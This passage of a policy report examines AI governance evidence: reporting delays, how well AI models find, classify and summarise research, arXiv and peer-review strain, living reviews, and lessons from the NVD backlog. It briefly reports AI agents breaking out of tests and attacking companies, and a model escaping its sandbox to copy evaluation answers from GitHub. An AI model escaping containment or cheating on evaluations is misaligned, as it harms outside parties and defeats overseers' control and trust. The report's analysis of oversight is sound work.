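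Reporting rules do not settle what to do about a model that may be dangerous now. The dispute over licences, bans and pauses depends largely on which mistake is easier to undo. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, although companies that have built their business around it may resist. Some AI decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, can't be reversed. So the case for waiting to regulate is strongest for harms that officials would notice early and could still correct, and weakest for the open release of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

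### Slow reports and fast ones

Critics say that international scientific reports arrive late and contain little that anyone would dispute. The delays in the International AI Safety Report support the first complaint. On the second, its February 2026 edition said that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company.

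That sentence looks complacent now, but it was not exactly wrong, because the report defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and people did stop the attack. The UN brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses a wider definition, under which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It says that the conditions for loss of control had all been present that summer: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. An official who compares the two documents will see a sharp change in expert opinion, but some of that change comes from the wider definition.

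Defenders of the slower approach reply that governments trust a report because many people from many countries have checked it, and that a faster report would lose this legitimacy. The UN brief is a partial test of this. It came out 26 days after METR published its investigation, and it took a strong position. According to the press release, the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the brief the same day, but his support is weak evidence of legitimacy because the panel is a UN body. Acceptance by a government that disliked the conclusions would be better evidence.

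A long review hasn't guaranteed that kind of acceptance either. The International AI Safety Report gave its reviewers plenty of time, but the United States is still missing from its advisory panel. Governments don't slow the report down, because they have no veto over the text. Most of the time presumably goes on drafting, reviewing and checking, and a short update on one subject needs less of that work than a book-length report.

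Before the UN's scientific panel on AI existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that small working groups publish their reports as preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them. Final versions would follow after wider consultation. An advisory council would review the main annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

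The panel did something similar with its brief, which it published as an "advance unedited version". The panel promises to post updates at the same address and list the earlier versions below them, so readers who compare them can see what has changed. Officials who read only the September news coverage may never learn of a correction.

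## How far can AI models do the reading?

International reports take experts months to write, and a newsletter covers only what its editor has read. An AI model can read thousands of papers, so researchers and officials have a reason to give it some of the work. That work consists of four tasks, and a model may do one well and another badly.

| Task | What counts as success | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
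| Finding documents | The model returns most of what an expert would want, and little else | Compare its list with an expert's |
| Sorting them | Its labels match an expert's about as often as a second expert's would | Have people label the same documents independently |
| Summarising them | Each claim matches its source, and nothing important is missing | Check claims against sources, and the sources against an expert's list |
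| Judging their quality | Work that the model rates highly holds up later | Wait for others to repeat the work, or plant errors and see if the model spots them |

### Finding papers

A newcomer who had no clear way to find relevant safety papers built a database with Claude's help. Claude first searched for AI safety papers and existing lists of them, and found about 350 papers. The newcomer then collected every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000 in total. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety, and wrote a summary and tags for each. The database now has close to 4,000 entries from 2020 onwards, and readers can submit missing papers.

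This method looks at a paper's own references rather than how often others cite it, so a new paper can qualify on the day it appears. But it underrepresents blog posts and other material that is not on arXiv, which excludes a large part of safety work. The results also depend on the starting papers. Papers by academics who study a relevant problem without citing the safety community may never reach three citations. Papers from 2020 and 2021 are especially likely to be missing, probably because they came out before many of the starting papers and could not cite them.

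Claude also set aside about 5,000 of the 8,000 papers, and the newcomer gives no estimate of how many of those were relevant. This may not matter much for the database's main purpose, which is to help its author begin projects. When the author is looking for datasets in little-known papers, for example, one good match is enough. But someone who wants to claim that nobody has tried an idea needs a much more complete search.

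*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial research agents, which search the web and write reports. Each agent received the topic of a highly cited survey article about language models and had to find the papers that its expert authors had organised into categories. There were 72 surveys, with an average of 53 such papers each. The study measured recall, the share of the relevant papers that an agent found, and precision, the share of its results that were relevant.

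The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the papers, or about 11 per survey. Gemini found 15%, Grok 13%, and the other four less than 7%. Precision was below 30% for every agent. In 119 of the 504 runs, the agent found the survey whose papers it was supposed to look for.

Those agents are now old, but when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three current ones, recall still reached only 25%. The agents reached that figure mainly by listing more papers, which lowered precision. An expert wouldn't score 100% either, since two people who survey the same topic choose different papers. Even so, a policy adviser who treats an agent's reference list as complete will probably miss most of what specialists consider central.

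### Sorting incidents

Sorting is easier to test because the model and the experts can work on the same documents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify records that human editors write for the AI Incident Database. The tracker shows policymakers which kinds of harm are becoming more common, and Time magazine has used its results. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study of whether models can classify incidents as consistently as people.

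Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified the same 10 incidents by severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, broad type of risk and narrower subtype. They used only the original reports, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each item. MIT then gave eight models the same instructions and compared their labels with the consensus.

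For cause and type of risk, MIT counted how often two labels matched exactly. Severity and risk level have a natural order, so calling a severe harm moderate is a smaller mistake than calling it trivial. For these, MIT used quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more and corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of incidents that one rater placed at level i and the other at level j. Eᵢⱼ is the share we would expect if each rater had used each level as often as they actually did, but assigned the levels at random. The weight wᵢⱼ is (i − j)², so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

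Suppose that three raters grade four incidents from 1 to 4.

| Incident | Ann | Ben | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed ambulance | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Deleted photographs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fake doctor video | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrongful arrest | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Ann and Ben differ by one level on two incidents. Their squared gaps are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. The squared gap expected by chance is the average over all 16 pairings of Ann's four grades with Ben's. That average is 2.5, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. Ann and Cat also agree exactly on two incidents, but they differ by three levels on the other two. Their squared gaps average 4.5, so kappa is 1 − 4.5/2.5 = −0.8.

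MIT's two reviewers rated the severity of each incident for ten types of harm. Across 100 ratings, their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.31. Their kappa for the EU risk level was 0.56. Experts therefore disagree a good deal about how serious an incident was, so a chart of average severity deserves some caution whether a person or a model did the rating.

With the original instructions, several models matched or beat the human figures on severity, cause and broad type of risk. This was easier than it sounds, because MIT compared the two reviewers with each other but compared the models with the consensus the reviewers reached after talking. Discussion removes some individual mistakes, so a competent third person would probably also agree with the consensus more than the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

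The models did much worse on the EU risk level. Four of the eight (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) had a negative kappa. MIT asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and to propose five clarifications to the instructions. MIT tested the clarifications separately and then together. With all of them included, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figures on all five classifications.

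This result does not independently confirm that the new instructions work. Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications after seeing where the models had gone wrong on these 10 incidents, and MIT then scored it on the same 10, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. The clarifications may also suit Opus 4.6 in particular, since they are in its own words.

Luck could also have helped, as it can on Chatbot Arena, because MIT tried six versions of the instructions and kept the best. Suppose all six were equally good and each produced the right label 60% of the time. Each version would have a 17% chance of getting at least 8 of 10 incidents right. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the six would do so is about 67%. In practice, versions of the same instructions tend to produce the same mistakes, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 17%.

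MIT calls for a larger study and plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check the new instructions. It also plans to reclassify the whole database with the updated model and instructions. It would be better to do the check before reclassifying, since people will cite the new charts as soon as they appear.

Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent model, giving the same label 94% of the time when MIT ran it repeatedly on the same incident. Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. Consistency makes trends less noisy, but a consistent model can still make the same mistake every time.

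Zhang and colleagues tested how well newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sort research papers by giving them the exact papers that the experts had used. On a sample of 10 surveys, the models' groups scored 36% for agreement with the experts' groups, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is identical. Two people who sorted the same papers scored only 23% for agreement with each other. However, people were much better at arranging the groups into a hierarchy that resembled the experts'. The models' hierarchies were too shallow, and GPT-5.6 Sol divided the papers into about 28 categories on average, while the experts had used 14. A model can put similar papers together, but an outline by a person is a better guide for a newcomer who wants to know how the parts of a field relate.

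### Summarising the research

Early chatbots were known for inventing references. According to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*, GPT-4o made up citations 78–90% of the time. That figure is out of date because the model is old and newer tools search for papers before they write.

OpenScholar, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, searches 45 million open-access papers, retrieves relevant passages and writes an answer with citations. The results appeared in *Nature* in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026). OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Sixteen experts with doctoral-level training compared its answers with those of other experts, and preferred OpenScholar's 51% of the time when it ran on a small model and 70% when it used GPT-4o.

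Length may explain part of that preference. The human answers averaged 424 words, while the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. A longer answer has room for more findings, but someone using the tool to save time might prefer the short one. Nature Asia (2026) reports that OpenScholar's developers think such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

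*DeepSurvey* (2026), published three months later, makes a bolder claim for a tool that writes whole survey articles. In the developers' own test, experts preferred the tool's surveys to human-written ones 83% of the time for overall quality and every time for depth. The tool follows citations from paper to paper to find material, then checks whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. The developers worry about unsupported claims partly because AI agents now read surveys too and may carry errors into new research.

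Experts prefer machine-written surveys, even though research agents miss three quarters of the papers that experts consider essential. These findings may not conflict, because the tests used different systems. But preference tests are also poor at detecting omissions, because a specialist can spot a false statement in a fluent text, but nothing in the text shows that a paper is missing. To find omissions, testers need a list of what the summary should include before anyone reads it.

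A citation to a real paper can also be misleading. A model may attribute a finding to the wrong paper, or describe what it learned in training instead of what the retrieved paper says, according to *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments*. The paper also notes that models come close to human accuracy when extracting specific facts from papers, but struggle when a task requires deeper knowledge of the subject. An official could therefore reasonably ask a model for the sample sizes of 50 studies, but should be more careful with its explanation of why the studies disagree.

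Research agents add a further difficulty because several models may pass text to one another before the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a way to find out which of them introduced an error. The method takes a random sample of sentences from each stage, discards those that need no citation, and checks the rest for mistakes. The test covered three open-source systems, with about 200 sentences for each agent.

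Readers can do a smaller version of this by picking ten cited sentences at random and checking them against their sources. Several errors would be a good reason to discard the summary, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is reliable, because ten sentences is a small sample.

### Judging quality

A reader with 1,282 new safety papers a year would benefit most from a model that could judge which ones to believe, but there is less evidence on how well models do this than on any other reading task. The newcomer's database includes Claude's scores for each paper's novelty, applicability and need for computing power, but its author advises against relying on them heavily. Nobody had compared the scores with expert opinion or with what later happened to the papers.

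*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) compares a model's first assessment of a manuscript with peer reviewers' decisions, which is one way to check such scores. A close match would help a conference screen submissions, but it would show only that the model predicts reviewers' decisions, and reviewers miss many flaws. In an earlier experiment at a large machine-learning conference, researchers inserted flaws into papers, and only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could identify some of the inserted flaws.

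Finding a specific flaw is a narrower task than judging whether a study's conclusion is sound, and models may improve at it much sooner. The AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack produced unreliable output, which is another reason for caution. For now, it seems sensible to use models to find possible problems in a paper, since an expert can check a specific problem quickly, but not to rely on them to establish that a paper is reliable.

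### More papers and more reviews

AI models also add to the amount of reading that people hope they will reduce. Gault (2026) reports in 404 Media that the preprint server arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling had taken eight years. Gault also says that computer science submissions grew sixfold in those two years, but according to The Insider (2026), only submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category did. The narrower claim is more plausible because total submissions only doubled.

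arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review first |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month, on top of a limit of three under consideration that dates from 2024 |

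The first rule, which arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), matters most to people who rely on summaries. It covers review articles, which describe other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Moderators used to accept both at their discretion. Now a journal or conference must have accepted the paper first, and The Decoder reports that authors have to provide proof. arXiv explained that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", as quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*.

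The rule spares readers many weak surveys. It also delays good ones for peer review, which may take months, and a survey in this field can be out of date within a year. Authors can still post a survey on a forum or their own website, but alert services that track arXiv will not pick it up there.

The threshold for a ban is high. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described it as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that do not exist (CERN Courier, 2026). A careful author can easily submit worthless papers without leaving such evidence. The monthly limit does not depend on detecting AI, but The Insider notes that a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so a group can take turns uploading. In October, the first month of the limit, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's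 *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total might have been higher without it.

ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* (2026) describes a study by the journal *Organization Science* that found submissions have risen dramatically since 2022 and their quality has fallen. Some of the growth is still worthwhile, since researchers use AI to analyse data and write code as well as to write papers. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told RMF24 that he can no longer go through all the new papers each day without AI tools to pick out the most valuable.

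Peer review is under similar pressure. Submissions to the ICML conference rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML with two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use a model to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to evaluate the paper or draft the review.

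The choice of policy made almost no difference to the outcome. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer and got slightly higher ratings from the senior reviewers who oversaw them.

Many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey of 1,486 people after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Estimates from detection software put the share of reviews written by people at only 52% under the ban and 37% under the permissive policy. Those shares are probably too low, because detectors often class a human review as AI-written if a model has polished it. In a separate analysis that has not been peer reviewed, the detection company Pangram estimated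 that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written.

The experiment measured the effect of the policies, not the effect of AI. Some reviewers in both groups used models, so the comparison can't show what would happen if everyone or no one did. It also compared the groups' decisions only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either group accepted the right papers. Readers who treat conference acceptance as a sign of quality may be relying on reviews partly written by a model, possibly for a reviewer who wasn't allowed to use one.

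### Evidence about the model or its maker

A reader may ask Claude to summarise a system card for Claude, or ask ChatGPT how serious OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was. The model might favour itself or its developer, or be harsher on them if training had taught it to be modest. Either bias would matter for the tools in this section. Claude selected the safety papers for the newcomer's database, and many papers in the field test Claude or come from Anthropic. If MIT adopts Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model will rate the severity of incidents that involve Anthropic and its competitors.

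None of the tests described above measures this kind of bias. MIT's pilot measured overall agreement with the reviewers without breaking it down by company, and 10 incidents would be too few for that breakdown.

Grading with models from several companies, as Artificial Analysis does, helps a little. But a developer with no model on the panel could still be at a disadvantage if each judge favoured its own company's models.

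MIT could easily test for the bias using incident reports it already has. It could take a few hundred, replace each company's name with a competitor's, and have the same model rate both versions. If Claude rated the same failure as less severe when the report named Anthropic, the facts could not explain the difference. The test would work best on obscure incidents, because a model might link a famous one to the real company despite the changed name.

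## Which new institutions have been proposed to read, check and summarise?

AI models can sort documents quickly, but they are much less reliable at judging which results to believe. Several proposals involve paying people to make these judgements or setting up an organisation to do so.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who is behind it | Who would pay | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living reviews | Keep a graded answer to one question up to date | Medical researchers, who developed the method | Research funders or governments | In medicine; AI safety has no established programme |
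| Evidence clearinghouse | Collect evaluations and rate how good they are | The EvalEval Coalition has built a tool for collecting them | Probably governments | In part |
| Alignment journal | Peer-review alignment research | Researchers on the safety forums | Grant-makers or universities | No established one |
| Paid summarising and replication | Explain papers and repeat experiments | Newsletter writers and forum users | Grant-makers | On a small scale |
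| Global safety body | Set containment standards and register failures | More than 400 scientists | Undecided | No |

### How a living review works

Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed living systematic reviews in 2014, because ordinary ones went out of date while doctors were still relying on them. After publishing a living review, the team keeps searching for new studies and revises its answer when the findings call for it. A team could use this method to study whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology.

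The team first has to define a precise question that specifies the people (adults with no laboratory training), the help they get (an AI model), the comparison (the internet without AI) and the outcome (completing a harmless procedure that needs the same skills as a dangerous one). The team publishes the question and methods in advance so that it can't later pick the version with the most striking answer.

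The team then writes a search that anyone could repeat, and runs it at set intervals, often monthly. Medical teams search journal databases and trial registers. A safety team would also have to search preprints, forum posts and system cards.

Two people separately check each study against the inclusion rules and discuss any disagreements. In this case, they might accept only experiments that take place in a real laboratory and randomly assign novices to the two groups. That would exclude the automatically graded question sets common in system cards, because a model that answers questions well may not be much help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

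If the studies are similar enough, the team combines them. It divides the success rate with AI by the success rate without it, and gives more weight to trials that measure this ratio more precisely. When a of n people succeed with AI and c of m succeed without it, the weight is:

w = 1 / (1/a − 1/n + 1/c − 1/m)

The logarithm of the combined ratio is the weighted average of the logarithms of the separate ratios. Two invented trials show how this works.

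| Invented trial | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 12 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 1.5 | 0.7 to 3.4 |
| Newer model | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 2.0 | 1.1 to 3.5 |
| Combined | | | 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.9 |

The team then grades its confidence in the evidence. Medical reviewers often use GRADE, a system with four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops one or more levels for each serious weakness, such as biased methods, conflicting results, too few participants, missing studies or a poor match with the question.

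The team also decides in advance what will trigger a new version. It might publish one whenever the interval stops including 1, the value that means "no effect", or whenever the grade changes. In the example, the interval includes 1 for the older trial alone but not for the two trials combined, so the newer trial would trigger an update. If a month's search finds nothing relevant, the team only changes the date of the last search.

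### Where the biology review would struggle

Laboratory trials are rare because each one needs dozens of volunteers and weeks of supervised bench time. The two invented trials have only 320 participants in total, so the review's rating would fall one level for imprecision. It would fall another because results from harmless procedures and older models are an imperfect guide to dangerous procedures and newer models. If companies had also withheld relevant studies, it would fall a third level, to "very low". The official reading the review would learn that AI nearly doubled novices' success in the available trials, but that this figure is a weak basis for a decision.

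Combining the trials is also a problem because the two groups used different models, whereas a drug stays the same from one trial to the next. The combined ratio of 1.8 therefore does not describe either group's models. The team could report each generation of models separately to show whether the help was increasing, but each result might then rest on a single trial, and the team would lose the precision gained by combining trials.

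Models also change faster than reviewers work. Borah and colleagues (2017) found that 195 registered medical reviews took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. Anthropic published three system cards between April and September 2026. A 67-week review that began when the first card was published would come out in the summer of 2027.

Company data may be the hardest problem. Developers run their own studies of biological risk and often publish too little detail for an outsider to interpret them. The team could ask for the missing numbers, but some of them might help an attacker. A government testing institute could read the numbers in confidence and publish only its grade, but other researchers would have to trust the grade without seeing the numbers.

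The biology review would still give officials something new, because the International AI Safety Report covers the same subject without a fixed search method. But biology is probably the wrong place to start. Questions that researchers can test entirely in software, such as how often a monitor catches a misbehaving agent, would suit the method better, because a team could rerun the experiments on each new model without waiting for papers.

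### What happened in medicine

Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, ran several living reviews during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one, reviewers assessed whether blood plasma from recovered patients helped people who were ill. The May 2020 version included eight studies with 32 patients, and the reviewers could draw almost no conclusions from them. By May 2023 the review included 33 randomised trials with nearly 25,000 participants, and the reviewers were highly confident that plasma did not reduce deaths among people with moderate to severe disease.

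The method worked about as well as it can in that case, but it depended on doctors around the world running trials of roughly the same treatment and publishing the results. AI safety lacks those conditions.

Reviews are expensive even without updates. Michelson and Reuter (2019) estimated that a systematic review costs about $141,000, mostly in researchers' time. At that price, initial reviews of ten safety questions would cost about $1.4 million, and the monthly searches would add to that.

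Cochrane lets a team stop updating a living review once new studies are unlikely to change the answer or the question no longer matters. But some COVID-19 reviews labelled as living never had a second version, and readers may not be able to tell whether a review is settled or abandoned. Putting the date of the last search at the top would help.

Cochrane has also had funding trouble, despite its reputation and decades of work. In March 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a major British public funder, stopped supporting Cochrane's editorial groups in the UK.

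### Clearinghouses, journals and paid checking

A clearinghouse would rate individual studies and leave readers to draw the overall conclusion. The US Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002 to do this for research on teaching. Its reviewers check each study against published standards, so a school can see whether a claim about a reading programme has good evidence. An AI version could check the evidence for a developer's claim that its model rarely deceives users.

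The EvalEval Coalition's database, Every Eval Ever, already collects evaluation results but leaves readers to judge whether a test was sound. Rating the tests would be much more work, and developers would dispute low ratings. A rating service may also need protection from changes of government. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled contracts that supported the What Works Clearinghouse.

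Researchers on AI safety forums have long discussed creating a journal for alignment research. Much of this research appears as forum posts or preprints, and conference reviewers may not know the subject well. A journal could also help survey writers, because arXiv now requires computer science review articles to be peer reviewed before it accepts them. This rule would also apply to a living review on AI safety.

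An alignment journal could be fragile. Distill, an online machine-learning journal that published influential interpretability work, began in 2017 and went on indefinite hiatus in 2021, with its volunteer editors citing burnout. An alignment journal would depend on the same small group of experts who already review for conferences, so it would probably have to pay them. It could also copy *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which takes submissions all year and has reviewers judge mainly whether the evidence supports the claims.

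Paid summarising already exists. Coefficient Giving funded Arb Research's yearly review of technical safety work, and the Alignment Newsletter offered its contributors money. Most of the newsletter's contributors stopped writing anyway, which suggests that grants may work better for a project with an end date than for weekly work.

Replication has less support. Since 2018, volunteers in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, many of them students, have tried to repeat published results. A funder who paid for replications could choose the results that matter most to policy. Replication would be fairly cheap where researchers have shared code and data, but very expensive where it means training a large model again.

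### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, more than 400 scientists published an open letter about AI models that had broken out of tests. The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, numbered 463 from 34 countries according to *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The list had reached 499 names by the time of InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), six days later. They made three requests:

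- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment immediately, and at first keep those models disconnected from the internet by default.
- An international body should set standards for safe ways to give such models more access, and should record and track containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents involving containment failure to that body, which would eventually make them public.

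David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said the group drafted it after talking to people in both AI and computer security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). "Regulator" may be too strong a word for the body they want, because the three requests would have it write standards and keep a register but do not mention fines, licences or who would pay. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a stronger "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models.

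The register would fill a gap, because victims can't report breaches they haven't noticed. InfoCom reports that Anthropic found its models had broken into three companies only after it examined more than 141,000 test runs, and that two of those companies learned of the breach from Anthropic. The register would also cover failures that harmed nobody outside the test. For example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of its sandbox and copied answers to its evaluation from GitHub. Laws that require companies to report only deaths or catastrophic damage would not cover this.

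Some people doubt that a new body is necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' call and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. The signatories partly agree, blaming some of the breaches on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Even if bad engineering is the cause, shared standards for sandboxes and a record of how they failed would be useful.

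Lack of political support is the larger obstacle. In September 2024, scientists asked governments to create AI safety authorities that could respond to incidents (Fortune, 2024). Another group called for international "red lines" a year later, but American opposition made concrete results unlikely, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Without the United States, a register would have no authority over the companies responsible for most of the breaches.

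The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also called for a global framework for risk assessment and independent evaluation. At a summit in Barbados, he asked governments, companies and donors to invest in AI expertise, particularly in poorer countries, many of which cannot assess AI systems themselves (TechCentral.ie). His request suggests possible funders, although AI companies that contributed money would gain some influence over the people who assess them.

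### When submissions outgrow the staff

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) does for software flaws roughly what a global register would do for AI failures. People who find a flaw get an identifying number for it through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program. NIST, the American standards agency, copies the CVE record into the NVD within about an hour. Its analysts then add a severity score, the type of flaw, the affected products and references. Security teams use this information to decide what to fix first.

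The analysts generally kept up until February 2024, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Then NIST let their contract lapse, although it had known since July 2022 that it would need a new contractor. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had provided about half of the database's funding in the 2023 financial year, did not renew its support. The new team was not fully trained until November 2024.

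NIST's backlog of unprocessed flaws grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST had promised to clear it by the end of September 2024, which would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month. It has never processed more than 5,000 in a month.

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every software flaw it lists. "This is just something we can't keep up with," NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and web browsers. It still lists other flaws, but analyses them only if a user asks and staff have time. It also moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled"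 category, so most of the old backlog was relabelled rather than analysed (NIST (2026)).

Setting priorities makes sense because attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but it works only if analysts handle the urgent cases quickly. The Inspector General's staff checked 226 flaws that attackers were already using and found that NIST had taken more than one working day to analyse 34% of them. NIST had told its analysts which flaws to put first but had set no deadline.

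Submissions then exceeded the forecasts for 2026, which ranged from 50,000 new flaws to about 70,000. According to the security company VulnCheck, the total had passed 100,000 by November, more than double the figure for all of 2025, and researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI (Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026)). If NIST matched its 2025 record of nearly 42,000 flaws analysed, it would cover less than half of the new ones.

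NIST has since asked the public which parts of the work AI could do and which should stay under human review (TechInformed). In September, CISA set out a plan to improve the quality of CVE records as their number rises (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

An institution that reviewed AI safety research could fall behind in the same way. Silva and Oduro counted 580 safety papers in 2024 and 1,282 a year later, so a team with just enough staff for the first year would have had more than twice as many papers to review in the second. The institution would need a rule for what to leave out before a backlog formed. It would also need funding that did not depend on a single contract.

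### One institution or several

The best argument for a single institution is that it would give everyone the same record to refer to. A CVE number lets a software company, a government and a hospital know they are discussing the same flaw. AI incidents have no equivalent, so nobody can add up the totals of the existing databases. A single body with legal powers could also receive confidential company data under one set of security rules, and companies would be less willing to send the same secrets to five competing reviewers.

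Duplication is a weaker argument against new institutions than it seems. CISA began its own analysis of software flaws in May 2024, and by the end of 2025 the two agencies had duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General put the waste at about $200,000, or less than $10 each time, without counting overheads. A second team that can continue when the first stops may be worth that much.

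The case for several institutions is strongest where the work requires judgment. Three specialists from the Inspector General's office scored 69 flaws, with two of them scoring each flaw, and the two agreed completely on only eight flaws (12%). Full agreement is a strict test because it requires the same answer on all eight parts of the score. Scorers who agreed on each part 77% of the time would match fully about 12% of the time, if their disagreements were independent. NIST replied that its own analysts get months of training and that it double-checks their scores. Still, a single institution would have published one score for each flaw, and readers would not have known that a second expert might disagree. An AI model was about as inconsistent as the specialists, so automation would not remove the problem.

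Having several institutions is a useful check only if they are independent. NIST and CISA, for example, used the same contractor. Safety reviewers could similarly share errors if they all relied on one AI model to find papers or on one company's account of an incident.

Funders can influence a single reviewer or several competing ones. A government that pays for the only reviewer can cut the reviewer's budget after an unwelcome finding, and companies could put pressure on the reviewer through that government. Competing reviewers could still publish the finding, unless they all depended on the same grant-maker. They might also compete for sponsors, as the AI Incident Database has begun to do, and soften their criticism to keep those sponsors.

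Several small teams have an advantage in speed because they can work on different questions at once. After the NVD stalled, a survey went to security professionals who had complained about the backlog. Of those who replied, 75% said they now relied on the NVD less, but 80% agreed that it still provided unique data. However, competitors will not necessarily take on slow and tedious work. CISA stopped listing affected products in December 2024, partly because the work took so long, which left NIST as the only government source.

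It therefore makes sense to have one shared register of incidents and evaluations, and several independent groups that judge what is in it. Software security already works partly this way, since many organisations issue CVE numbers under common rules. But the CVE Program shows that the register needs more than one source of money. The program nearly collapsed in 2025, when its federal contract was about to expire, but CISA stepped in at the last minute, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). People who depended on the program then began trying to set up an independent foundation to run it.
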